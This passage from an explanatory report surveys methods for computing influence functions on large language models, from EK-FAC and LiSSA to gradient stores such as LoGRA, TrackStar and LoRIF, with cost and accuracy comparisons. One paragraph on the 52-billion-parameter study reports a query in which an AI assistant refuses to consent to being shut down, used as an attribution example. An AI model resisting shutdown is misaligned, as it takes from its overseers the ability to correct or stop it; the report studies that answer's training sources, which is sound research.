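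With a million examples of equal curvature, this error would be one part in a million, so it hardly matters for a single document, but it matters more for groups. If the analyst removes a fifth of the data, adding up the single scores gives only 80% of the true shift in this model. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) therefore adds a second-order correction, which improved the correlation with the true effects in linear models. In the example with three numbers, the next term of the series moves the estimate from −1 to −1.33.

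### Solving for one query at a time

For an 8B model, H has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Even with somewhere to store it, a standard inversion would take about 5 × 10²⁹ operations, or 40 million chip-years. The formula only needs one vector, though. If x is the solution of

Hx = g_q,

then the score of each example is x · g_z divided by n. One solution serves all million training examples. Starting from the training gradients instead would require a million solutions.

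The conjugate gradient method finds x using only Hessian-vector products. Each step computes one product and moves in a direction that preserves the progress of earlier steps. The number of steps grows with the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature. If that ratio is 10,000, a standard bound gives about 265 steps for an error of 1%. Each product over the full training set takes 34 to 51 chip-hours in the running example, so one query could take 9,000 chip-hours or more.

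Retraining without one disputed document takes 17 chip-hours, less than one of those products. Sun and Valaee (2026), in *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models*, warn that an exact solution can take more compute than retraining. They rewrite the problem so that its size depends on the number of training examples and outputs instead of parameters. This suits a large model with a small dataset, if the model behaves almost linearly throughout training. With a million examples, the resulting matrix would have a trillion entries even if each example had only one output. A language model has an output for every word in its vocabulary at every position.

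LiSSA, a stochastic series that Koh and Liang found more practical, uses a small batch for each product. It repeats

r ← g_q + (I − αH̃) r,

where H̃ is the Hessian on the current batch and α is a small step size. The estimate of x is αr. For a single direction with a curvature of 0.5, a gradient of 1 and α = 1, the values of r are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 1/0.5 = 2.

The error shrinks slowly in directions of low curvature. If α times the curvature is 0.001, 37% of the error remains after 1,000 steps. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) note in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that accurate results often take thousands of steps. With batches of 500 in the running example, 5,000 steps take 85 to 128 chip-hours, and the computation must be repeated for each query.

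Arnoldi iteration produces results that later queries can reuse. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by H repeatedly and makes each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. After a few hundred products, a small matrix describes how H acts on these vectors, and its eigenvectors approximate the directions of largest curvature. The analyst projects every gradient onto those directions, where inverting H only requires dividing by a few numbers. Schioppa and colleagues used this method in 2022 on vision transformers with 300 million parameters, the largest models in any influence study up to then. For an 8B model, each direction takes 16 GB, so 100 of them take 1.6 TB. The method also discards the low-curvature directions, which the exact formula weights most heavily.

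### Damped Gauss-Newton and its effect on rankings

All these methods can fail if H has no inverse or has negative curvature in some directions. Both are common in large networks, because many different parameter settings fit the data equally well and developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. The usual remedy is to replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs but treats the outputs as linear in the parameters.

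A model with output θ² and loss ½(θ² − 1)² has a true curvature of −0.5 at θ = 0.5, which would reverse the sign of every influence score. The Gauss-Newton curvature G is the square of the output's slope, which at this point is (2θ)² = 1. G is never negative, but it can be zero, so analysts add a damping constant λ to the curvature in every direction and use (G + λI)⁻¹.

Damping stabilizes the calculation but also changes which examples rank highest. Suppose a model has one direction with curvature 1 and another with curvature 0.01, and the query's gradient is (1, 1). Example A has gradient (1, 0) and example B has gradient (0, 0.05). With damping λ, and ignoring the factor 1/n, their scores are 1/(1 + λ) and 0.05/(0.01 + λ).

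| Damping λ | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.005 | 1.00 | 3.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

B ranks first until λ passes about 0.04, and A ranks first at higher values. Grosse and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer, which would be 0.05 here and would put A first. Setting λ to a hundredth of the average would put B well ahead. With very heavy damping, all directions get almost the same weight and the ranking becomes the same as GradDot's.

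The best damping value λ depends partly on how long the model trained. In a direction with almost no curvature, damping caps the weight at 1/λ, while SOURCE caps it at the sum of the learning rates. In the earlier example with 1,000 steps, that sum is 10, which corresponds to λ = 0.1. With this λ, the direction with a curvature of 0.001 gets a weight of 9.90, close to SOURCE's 9.95. A well-chosen λ can therefore capture much of the effect of stopping training early.

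### K-FAC and EK-FAC

G is as large as H, so it needs an approximation that is small and easy to invert. James Martens and Roger Grosse developed one such approximation, K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), in 2015 to speed up training. It starts from the fact that, for the usual language-model loss, G equals the average of ggᵀ, where g is a gradient computed after replacing the real next tokens with tokens sampled from the model's predictions.

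K-FAC ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block of G per layer. Within a layer, the gradient for each weight is again δⱼxₖ, an output gradient times an input, so the curvature entry for two weights is the average of (δⱼδⱼ′)(xₖxₖ′). K-FAC approximates this by averaging δⱼδⱼ′ and xₖxₖ′ separately and multiplying the results. Two small matrices then describe the whole block: A, the average of xxᵀ, and S, the average of δδᵀ. If V is a gradient arranged in the shape of W, applying the block's inverse to it only requires computing S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

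The product of averages can be wrong. Suppose x² is 1 and δ² is 9 on one text, and the other way round on another. The average of the products is 9, but the product of the averages is 5 × 5 = 25. EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one. For a language model it works as follows:

1. Run the model on a sample of training texts, sample a next token at each position from its predictions, and run the backward pass with those tokens.
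2. In each layer, average xxᵀ and δδᵀ over all tokens to get A and S.
3. Compute the eigenvectors of A and S, which form the columns of two matrices, Q_A and Q_S.
4. Run the sampling and backward passes again. For each text, rotate the layer's gradient D to Q_SᵀDQ_A and square every entry. The averages of these squares are the corrected curvatures, Λ.
5. For a query, rotate its gradient in the same way, divide each entry by the matching entry of Λ plus λ, and rotate the result back.
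6. Multiply the result by each training gradient and add up the products over the layers.

Step 4 also corrects for dependence between tokens. If the tokens of a text contribute similar terms to its gradient, the curvature can be up to T times larger than if the T tokens were independent. Grosse and colleagues compute A and S as if the tokens were independent but use the full gradient of each text for Λ.

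For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the storage in half precision is as follows.

| Matrix | Entries | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| The layer's weights | 16.8 million | 34 MB |
| The exact block of G | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 563 TB |
| Q_A | 16.8 million | 34 MB |
| Q_S | 16.8 million | 34 MB |
| Λ | 16.8 million | 34 MB |

For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, EK-FAC stores M/P + P/M + 1 numbers per weight. This is 3 for a square layer and 4.8 for the feed-forward layers of the 8B model in the Llama 3 report, which have widths of 4,096 and 14,336. The factors for all these feed-forward layers together take about 54 GB.

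In the running example, fitting these factors to 100,000 of the training texts takes roughly six chip-hours, about half of it for the covariances and rotations. Step 5 then takes about one second per query, compared with 85 chip-hours or more for LiSSA. When EK-FAC is used for the inverse, most of the compute goes to the training gradients, which take 17 chip-hours.

### The 52-billion-parameter study

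In August 2023, Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute influence functions for language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They measured influence on the log-probability of a whole answer given its prompt. To reduce computation, they scored only the feed-forward parameters, treated attention as fixed, and divided the layers of the largest models into smaller blocks. For most experiments they searched at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, a fraction of the pretraining data. At the speed assumed in the running example, computing the gradients for 10 million sequences would alone take about 1,100 chip-hours on the 52B model. They batched the queries so that the same gradients could be used for several queries.

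One query was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For the 810M model, the 20 most influential sequences shared short phrases with the response, such as "continue" and "existing", but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. For the 52B model, the most influential sequence came from a science fiction novel in which the computer Hal has to part from its crew. On other queries too, larger models were influenced by texts that had a similar theme to the query but shared few words with it. However, a text's influence fell almost to zero if its key phrases came in the opposite order from the query's.

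The scores also suggested that no single document explains most answers. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of the sequence would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. No sequence reached 1 for the eight queries whose score distributions the paper plots, and scores above 0.1 were rare. In the 22B model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Someone looking for the document behind an answer may therefore find thousands that each contributed a little.

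These results are for pretrained models, but many of the answers came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant. Grosse and colleagues also set aside some high-scoring sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these sequences often looked irrelevant. It remained unclear whether their scores were errors or real influence.

Grosse and colleagues tested accuracy by comparing the scores with the effect of a small adjustment to the trained model, not with retraining. They used 500 training examples per task on several small networks, and then five queries on the 810M model. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA, and both beat plain gradient products. With ten queries on the small networks, EK-FAC was also orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA. The study showed that EK-FAC is a good substitute for LiSSA, but left open whether either method predicts the effect of retraining.

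Computing influence functions on models with tens of billions of parameters is no longer unusual. In 2026, Heo and colleagues used EK-FAC scores as the reference for testing compressed gradients on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters.

### Avoiding or refining the approximation

DataInf, which Yongchan Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes less computation than EK-FAC and is meant for models fine-tuned with LoRA. LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. A rank-8 addition to a 4,096 by 4,096 layer has 65,536 parameters, while the full layer has 16.8 million.

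DataInf approximates the curvature of each layer by the average of ggᵀ over the training gradients, plus damping. It then averages the inverses instead of inverting the average. This is convenient because the inverse for a single gradient has a simple form:

(ggᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ) [I − ggᵀ/(λ + g · g)].

DataInf reduces the calculation to dot products, with no eigenvectors or iterations, but it does this by averaging inverses instead of inverting the average, which gives a different answer. For example, if a model has one parameter, two examples have squared gradients of 1 and 9, and the damping term λ is 1, the correct inverse is 1/(5 + 1) = 0.17. DataInf gives the average of 1/2 and 1/10, which is 0.30. The theoretical bound on this error grows with the number of parameters, so the method suits LoRA better than full fine-tuning.

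*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* introduces ASTRA, which uses more compute to correct EK-FAC's errors. ASTRA starts with the EK-FAC solution x and computes the difference between the query's gradient and (G + λI)x. It then applies the EK-FAC inverse to this difference, adds the result to x and repeats. For a gradient of 1, if EK-FAC estimates a damped curvature of 1 as 1.25, the first solution is 0.8 instead of 1, and the next two are 0.96 and 0.992. LiSSA makes the same kind of correction but without EK-FAC's rescaling, so it converges very slowly in directions of low curvature.

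Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, estimate that ASTRA needs hundreds of these updates for each query. In the running example, 200 updates with batches of 500 take three to five chip-hours. For one query, this adds modestly to the 17 chip-hours of training gradients, but for 100 queries the updates take at least 340 chip-hours.

### Sampling instead of inverting

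Kreer and colleagues avoid the inverse. Their method repeatedly adds random noise to the trained parameters, while gradient steps on the training loss and a pull toward the starting point keep the model nearby. At each draw, it records the loss on every training example and every query. A training example gets a high score if its loss tends to rise and fall with the query's loss. The Bayesian influence function is the covariance between these two losses, with the opposite sign.

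The covariance matches the classical formula in simple cases. For the numbers 1, 2 and 6, the variance of the sampling distribution of θ is 1/3. The slope of the loss on the 6 is −3, so its covariance with θ is −3 × 1/3 = −1, the same as the earlier influence estimate. Kreer and colleagues proved that, for models with an invertible Hessian, the classical score is the leading term of the covariance, which also includes higher-order effects. The pull toward the starting point acts as damping.

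Kreer and colleagues compared the running time of a sampling method with that of EK-FAC on Pythia models, using four A100 GPUs. For the largest models, sampling was about 100 times faster, with the same peak GPU memory. But the test scored only 400 training texts of 150 tokens for 18 queries, and sampling used 2,000 draws. EK-FAC had to be fitted before it could score anything, and they fitted it on a representative set of one million texts. They also had to use memory-saving settings that move part of the work to the CPU. For the 2.8B model, the fitted factors took up 41 GiB of disk.

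The advantage disappears with more training data, because every draw requires a forward pass over all the examples. In the running example, one pass takes 5.7 chip-hours, so 2,000 draws would take more than 11,000 chip-hours, compared with about 23 for EK-FAC, including the fit. For 400 texts of 512 tokens, sampling would take about six chip-hours, roughly as long as fitting EK-FAC to 100,000 texts. Sampling is more attractive for token-level questions, since the same draws give the influence of every training token on every query token.

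Kreer and colleagues tested accuracy separately from speed, using the linear datamodeling score. On a small CIFAR-10 network, sampling and EK-FAC scored similarly, and EK-FAC was about five times faster. On Pythia-14M, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, EK-FAC scored 0.221 and a plain gradient comparison 0.198, while sampling scored only 0.110 even after a wide search for good settings. Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sampling from language models and expect better samplers to close the gap. Until then, sampling's shorter running time in the speed comparison is of limited use.

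### What the scores estimate

Faster methods are useful only if the quantity they approximate is useful, and researchers have disputed for years whether it is. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021) found that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on several tasks and found consistently poor performance in most settings. The researchers point to errors in approximating the inverse and to fine-tuning that may not have converged. More fundamentally, they argue that a model's parameters can change without a corresponding change in its behavior.

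In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) accept that influence estimates for neural networks often match leave-one-out retraining poorly. They divide the discrepancy into five parts and find that three dominate. Retraining starts from scratch and can end at a different solution, damping holds the parameters near their trained values, and training usually stops before it reaches a minimum. The errors from the linear approximation and from solving for the inverse are smaller.

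Bae and colleagues argue that the scores approximate something else, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Instead of retraining, it starts from the finished model and minimises

(average change in outputs on the training data) + ε · (loss on z) + (λ/2) · (distance from the trained parameters)².

A Bregman divergence, a distance derived from the loss, measures the change in outputs. With a negative ε, the model gets worse at z while its other outputs and its parameters change as little as possible. This small adjustment is well defined even if the model has not converged, and applying the influence derivation to it gives exactly the damped Gauss-Newton formula. Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against it.

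The reply explains what the scores mean, but the scores still don't estimate the effect of retraining. Bae and colleagues think the PBRF is good enough for finding mislabelled or influential examples. It is less suitable for finding out whether the model would have learned to read contracts without a certain document. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss such large changes, including the formation of complex circuits during training.

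*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from a different argument. If training continues with one example weighted differently, influence estimates describe the change in the parameters for a limited time, then become less accurate. The paper concludes that influence functions can generally predict the effect of brief fine-tuning but not of full retraining.

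In 2025, Mlodozeniec and colleagues proposed a more favorable interpretation in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. They ask how removing an example changes the distribution of models that random training runs could produce. In this setting, influence functions are a limit of differentiating through a long training run, and the result doesn't assume that the loss has a single minimum. This fits their results on the concrete dataset, where the predictions matched averages over many seeds far better than they matched individual retrained models. Under this interpretation, the score describes a training procedure, so a tenant disputing a particular model's answer would have more use for the PBRF, which describes one finished model.

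The effects of removing many examples at once are easier to detect. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC to find indirect sentences, which help a model learn a grammatical rule without containing the construction itself. They trained five 67-million-parameter models on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 constructions, they removed the 60,000 highest-scoring indirect sentences and retrained from scratch with the same initial parameters and data order.

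For every construction and every model, removing the sentences chosen by influence score lowered accuracy on new test sentences more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences chosen for a different construction lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points, so the chosen sentences were not just generally useful text. Dai and colleagues treat their scores as estimates of the PBRF, but the scores clearly carried information about retraining too. The experiment removed 2.5% of the data at a time, so it doesn't show that the score of any single sentence is reliable.

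### Whether better curvature gives better scores

If the scores only approximate a local adjustment, a more accurate inverse might not make them more useful. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence*, using GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the text and another on the text without sentences that contain a particular construction, such as the one in "The boy hurt himself". They kept only the test sentences that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, then counted how many of the ten top-scoring training sentences contained the construction.

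K-FAC did best on all four constructions, and a plain gradient comparison consistently did worst. EK-FAC's correction hardly helped. The table gives the average share of correct sentences in the top ten, from a smaller test on 500,000 sentences per construction. The compressed version of K-FAC never builds the full rescaled gradient.

| Method | Damping 0.01 | Damping 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 55.4% | 56.1% |
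| K-FAC | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| K-FAC, compressed | 52.7% | 54.1% |

Changing the damping by a factor of ten moved these averages by no more than 1.4 points. Individual sentences may still have swapped ranks, as A and B did, because the averages depend only on how many of the ten were relevant.

K-FAC's advantage did not extend to facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, where TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients, did slightly better. At most 35% of the sentences in any method's top ten mentioned both parts of the fact. For the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one part. Dai and colleagues showed that a sentence can also matter without containing the construction or fact in question, so this test underestimates all the methods to some extent.

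Tests based on retraining also give mixed results. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* found that reducing EK-FAC's errors improved attribution. But EK-FAC's lead over plain gradients on Pythia-14M, 0.221 to 0.198, is small next to standard deviations above 0.1. In the leave-one-out replays on OLMo-3-7B, AdamW-influence with compressed gradients clearly beat EK-FAC with full gradients, so following the optimizer through a short run seems to have mattered more than modeling curvature in detail.

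For a single query in the running example, fitting K-FAC adds about three chip-hours to the 17 needed for the training gradients, which seems worthwhile given how poorly plain gradients did on grammar. Computing EK-FAC's corrected eigenvalues takes about three more. ASTRA adds three to five chip-hours per query, which is harder to justify unless the analyst can check on a few retrained models that it brings the scores closer to the real effects.

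## Answering many queries on the same model

Influence functions compare a query with every training example, so each new query needs all the training gradients. In the running example, preparing the query's gradient with EK-FAC takes about a second, while computing a million training gradients takes 17 chip-hours. If a tenant disputes one answer this week and another next week, the analyst needs a second pass over the data unless they saved reusable results from the first.

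### Recomputing, batching, filtering or storing

One training gradient can be used for many queries at once. Computing the gradient of a 512-token text takes about 1,500 times as many operations as multiplying that gradient by one query's gradient, so extra queries add little arithmetic. However, each query's gradient takes up 16 GB of memory on a chip that also has to hold the model.

Grosse and colleagues therefore stored each query's rescaled gradient as a rank-32 matrix per layer, as Li, Le and colleagues note in *LoRIF* (2026). Each matrix is stored as two thin factors with 32 columns each, so a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs needs 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Over the whole 8B model, this reduces the storage per query from 16 GB to roughly 0.2 GB. Multiplying by the thin matrices adds about 0.4% to the pass for each query, so 100 queries take about 24 chip-hours together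 instead of 1,700 separately. However, this only helps with queries the analyst already has.

Filtering the documents first also saves compute. A keyword search can pick 10,000 candidates, and computing their gradients takes ten minutes. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, warn that such a filter can miss influential texts that share few words with the query. It might well have missed the science fiction passage that ranked first for the 52B model's answer about being shut down. Filtering by the similarity of the model's activations is not obviously safer. In a test on GPT-2, Li and colleagues found that such similarities had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of only 0.010, which means they barely predicted the effect of retraining.

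The remaining option is a gradient store, which holds a compressed copy of every training gradient. The table gives chip-hours for the running example, excluding the few hours needed to fit the curvature. The figures are based on a 1.8 TB store, which takes about 14 minutes to read at the disk speed in Li and colleagues' tests.

| Approach | One query | 100 queries together | 100 queries, one at a time |
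|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute every gradient | 17 | 24 | 1,700 |
| Recompute 10,000 candidates per query | 0.2 | 17 | 17 |
| Build a store and read it | 17 | 17 | 40 |

If building the store takes P hours and, for each batch, reading it takes L hours and recomputing the gradients takes R, the store saves time once the number of batches exceeds P/(R − L). Here that is 17/(17 − 0.2), or just over 1, so the store saves time from the second batch onward. Filtering is much harder to beat on time, and its main drawback is that it may miss documents.

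Choe and colleagues put the price of disk space at about $0.03 per terabyte per hour and the price of an A100 chip at $4 per hour. At those prices, storing 1.8 TB costs about $39 a month and a 17-hour pass costs $68, so keeping the store is worthwhile if a new query comes in at least every seven weeks. Storing the full gradients, which take up 16 petabytes, would cost $480 per hour. A store also becomes out of date when the developer trains the model further, because the gradients belong to one set of parameters.

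### Random projection and TRAK

A store can use the same random projection that shortens TracIn's gradients. TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies influence functions to gradients that a random matrix P has reduced to k numbers each:

score = (Pg_q)ᵀ (PHPᵀ)⁻¹ (Pg_z).

The matrix in the middle describes the curvature among the k numbers. TRAK estimates it by multiplying the projected training gradients with each other. For k = 4,096, the matrix has only 16.8 million entries, so TRAK can invert it directly, without K-FAC's assumptions about layers.

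For a large model, the projection is the difficult part. Choe and colleagues calculate that storing P would take 128 TB for an 8B model if each gradient is projected to k = 4,096 numbers. A program can generate the entries of P as it needs them, but the multiplication still takes 2kN = 8,192N operations per text, 2.7 times the work of computing the gradient of a 512-token text. TRAK ran out of memory on 80 GB chips when Choe and colleagues tried it on models with more than a billion parameters.

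### Projecting the two sides of a layer

Choe and colleagues' method, LoGRA, avoids the giant matrix. Since a layer's gradient for one token is the product of its output gradient δ and its input x, LoGRA can shorten both vectors with small random matrices before multiplying them:

Σₜ (P_out δₜ)(P_in xₜ)ᵀ.

This gives the same result as building the full gradient and multiplying it by P_out on one side and P_in on the other. With 64 numbers per side, the gradient for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs shrinks from 16.8 million numbers to 4,096. The projection matrices for an 8B model take about 1 GB in total.

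Since LoGRA never needs the full weight gradients, the backward pass can skip them. In principle, this reduces the work from 6N to a little over 4N operations per token, and the time to build the store from 17 to about 12 chip-hours. The saving seems to be smaller in practice. On a 410-million-parameter model, Liu and colleagues found that computing the unused weight gradients made attribution 7% to 19% slower.

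An 8B Llama model has 224 of these layers, so each text takes 1.8 MB in half precision, which gives the 1.8 TB in the table above. Choe and colleagues built a 3.5 TB store for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from one billion tokens of web text. At the speed they measured, building it takes 59 hours on one A100. Comparing 256 queries with the whole store then takes less than two hours, while they estimate that EK-FAC would need 11,300 hours.

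The resulting speedup of about 6,500 times excludes the time to build the store. Including that time, the first 256 queries take 61 hours, which is about 185 times faster than EK-FAC. The EK-FAC program also held only four queries at a time, so it needed 64 passes over the data. With Grosse and colleagues' rank-32 queries, it could probably have needed only a few passes.

On three small benchmarks, LoGRA was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC and clearly more accurate than the other methods tested. Choe and colleagues also tried replacing the random matrices with K-FAC's directions of largest curvature. This helped on two image datasets but not on GPT-2, so they used random matrices for the large models. They had enough compute to process far more than a billion tokens, but stopped there because they ran out of disk space.

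### A store for a pretraining corpus

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, went further with TrackStar, which uses the same two-sided projection. They trained an 8B model on two passes through the English part of C4, which contains 365 million passages of web text (160 billion tokens), and stored a projected gradient for every passage. At 65,536 numbers per passage, the gradients took up 87 TB. Computing them at the running example's speed takes about 5,300 chip-hours, half as many as training the model.

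TrackStar prepares each gradient in four steps:

1. Divide every entry by its typical size, which the optimizer has already estimated during training.
2. Project the result.
3. Reduce the directions in which gradients are usually large, using a curvature estimate from both training texts and queries.
4. Scale the result to length 1.

The score is the dot product of two such vectors. Step 3 takes the queries into account because many of them share a template, such as "is located in the following country", and passages that resemble the template would otherwise fill the top of the list. A different kind of query therefore requires redoing the last two steps for the whole store, but not the gradient pass.

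Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on 5,415 factual questions. For each retrieved passage, they trained the finished model on it for one step and measured how much the probability of the answer rose, which they call the tail-patch score. The table gives the average score for the top ten passages and the share of questions for which at least one of those ten stated the fact.

| Method | Tail-patch score | Fact in the top ten |
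|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | +2.11% | 51.5% |
| TrackStar without step 3 | +1.95% | 39.3% |
| TrackStar without steps 3 and 4 | +0.04% | 1.5% |
| BM25 keyword search | +0.83% | 84.5% |
| Gecko text similarity | +0.54% | 82.6% |

Step 4 matters most, because long and irrelevant passages often have large gradients. The keyword search was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but training on those passages changed the answer less. A search engine is therefore the better tool for finding a citation for an answer, and it needs no gradients.

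Results from small tests may not hold for a store this large. When Chang and colleagues gave TRAK 300 wrong candidates per question, its mean reciprocal rank (1 if the first result is always right) was 0.401. With 19.6 million candidate sentences, it was 0.001. They attribute most of this failure to TRAK's lack of step 4 and to the output it differentiates.

### How many numbers to keep

Chang and colleagues' results for models with 154 million and one billion parameters had nearly levelled off at 65,536 stored numbers per passage. Results for the 8-billion-parameter model were still improving at that size, but a larger store would not have fit in memory.

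*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains why influence functions need so many numbers. The usual argument for random projection is that it roughly preserves the distances between gradients. But influence functions also invert the curvature, and projection can cause much larger errors in that step.

Suppose a model has two directions with curvatures 1 and 0.01, and the projection adds the two entries of each gradient into one number. The exact influence of the gradient (1, 0) on itself is 1, and that of (0, 1) is 1/0.01 = 100. After projection, both gradients are 1 and the curvature is 1.01, so both influence scores are 0.99. With damping of 1, the exact scores are 0.50 and 0.99, and both projected scores are 0.50. Damping reduces the worst error from a factor of 100 to a factor of two.

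Hu and colleagues proved that this holds generally. Without damping, the projection must keep at least as many numbers as the curvature matrix has nonzero directions, which can be about as many as there are training examples. With damping λ, the requirement grows with the effective dimension,

d = Σ σⱼ/(σⱼ + λ),

where σⱼ is the curvature in direction j. For an error of ε, on the order of d/ε² numbers are enough. If 1,000 directions have curvature 1 and a million have curvature 0.0001, damping of 0.1 gives an effective dimension of about 1,900. Stronger damping reduces it further, but also moves the scores toward plain gradient products.

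These results apply to queries whose gradients are linear combinations of the training gradients. A new query's gradient usually has a component outside the space spanned by the training gradients. This component doesn't affect the exact score, but projection mixes some of it into the approximate score. The resulting extra error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of values kept, so halving it requires storing four times as many values.

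In Li and colleagues' tests of LoGRA on GPT-2, the LDS rose from 0.137 with a 36 GiB store to 0.214 with 144 GiB and 0.312 with 575 GiB. The time needed to read the store grows in proportion to its size, and the memory needed for the curvature matrix grows with the square of the number of values kept per layer. When 147,456 values are kept for one of GPT-2's larger layers, that matrix alone takes more than 80 GB.

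### LoRIF

LoRIF, short for Low-Rank Influence Functions, reduces both the store and the curvature matrix. A layer's projected gradient is a small matrix, which LoRIF approximates by the product of two vectors, uvᵀ. For a 64 by 64 matrix, this means storing 128 numbers instead of 4,096. The dot product of two approximated gradients is then

(u_q · u_z)(v_q · v_z).

The approximation is rough, keeping 30% to 39% of the gradients' squared size in GPT-2 and OLMo-3-7B, and 55% to 74% in Apertus-70B. But it frees enough space for a much larger projection, and Li and colleagues found that the larger projection improves accuracy more than using the same space for additional pairs of vectors.

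For the curvature, LoRIF finds the r directions in which the stored gradients are largest and treats the curvature everywhere else as zero, leaving only the damping. The score becomes

(1/λ) [g_q · g_z − Σⱼ σⱼ/(σⱼ + λ) · aⱼbⱼ],

where aⱼ and bⱼ are the components of the two gradients along direction j, and the sum covers the r directions. Where the curvature is large, the sum cancels nearly all the agreement between the gradients, which is also what the exact inverse does. For D numbers per layer, the memory falls from D² to Dr.

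The next table is for GPT-2 with 232,585 training sequences and 487 queries. EK-FAC stores only its curvature factors and recomputes the gradients.

| Method | LDS | Storage | Time for all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, large store | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
| LoGRA, large store | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
| TrackStar, large store | 0.262 | 575 GiB | 241 s |
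| LoGRA, medium store | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 s |
| LoRIF, medium store | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 s |
| LoRIF, small store | 0.139 | 4 GiB | 3 s |
| LoGRA, small store | 0.137 | 36 GiB | 16 s |
| Projected gradient products | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 s |

LoRIF's advantage is clearest for the medium and small stores, where it matches LoGRA in about a ninth of the space. The large LoRIF store is more accurate than LoGRA's, but it took six hours to build instead of 37 minutes, because it keeps 32 pairs of vectors per layer.

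Most of LoRIF's loss in accuracy comes from compressing the individual gradients. When Li and colleagues skipped that step and kept only the truncated curvature, the LDS rose to 0.388, almost the same as EK-FAC's, but the store took up 2,298 GiB.

Recomputation probably doesn't have to take the 20 hours that EK-FAC took. LoGRA's gradient pass over the same sequences took about 15 minutes, so a program that held more queries in memory should finish much sooner. Software alone can make a large difference. In Liu and colleagues' replay test on GPT-2, scoring 64 queries with full-gradient EK-FAC took 17 seconds in their own library and 171 seconds in Bergson, another library.

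Retraining the larger models on many subsets was impractical, so Li and colleagues used a tail-patch score. They trained OLMo-3-7B for one step on the top 8 examples together and Apertus-70B on the top 48, so the scores are comparable only within each model. The training sets contained 2.2 million and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, respectively. OLMo ran on one H200 chip, while computing the gradients for Apertus took two.

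| Model and method | Tail-patch score | Storage | Time for 1,000 queries | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, LoGRA | 0.546% | 1,639 GiB | 782 s | 68 hours |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF, small store | 0.495% | 81 GiB | 36 s | 68 hours |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF, large store | 0.986% | 647 GiB | 470 s | 72 hours |
| Apertus-70B, LoGRA | 0.177% | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s | 180 hours |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF, small store | 0.262% | 334 GiB | 223 s | 186 hours |
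| Apertus-70B, LoRIF, large store | 0.391% | 1,335 GiB | 844 s | 200 hours |

The build times fit the running example well. At its assumed speed, 2.2 million texts of 1,024 tokens would take 66 hours on a 7B model. LoRIF's large OLMo store takes four hours longer to build than LoGRA's but saves about five minutes per 1,000 queries, so it makes up the extra time after 46,000 queries. The large Apertus store does so after 295,000. Few analysts will run that many queries on one model, so accuracy is the better reason to build the large stores.

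Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATHENA*, used the same combination of two-sided projection and truncated curvature to choose training demonstrations for a robot-control model with billions of parameters. This combination reduced the computation from 8,054.6 GPU-hours, with an ordinary projection and a full inverse, to 25.7.

### Choosing directions and storing single bits

LoGRA and LoRIF mostly project at random, although some directions affect the scores far more than others. GraSS, a method from 2025, keeps only some of a gradient's entries and then applies a random projection matrix that is mostly zeros, which takes less computation than a dense one. Heo and colleagues asked which k directions an analyst should keep when future queries are unknown.

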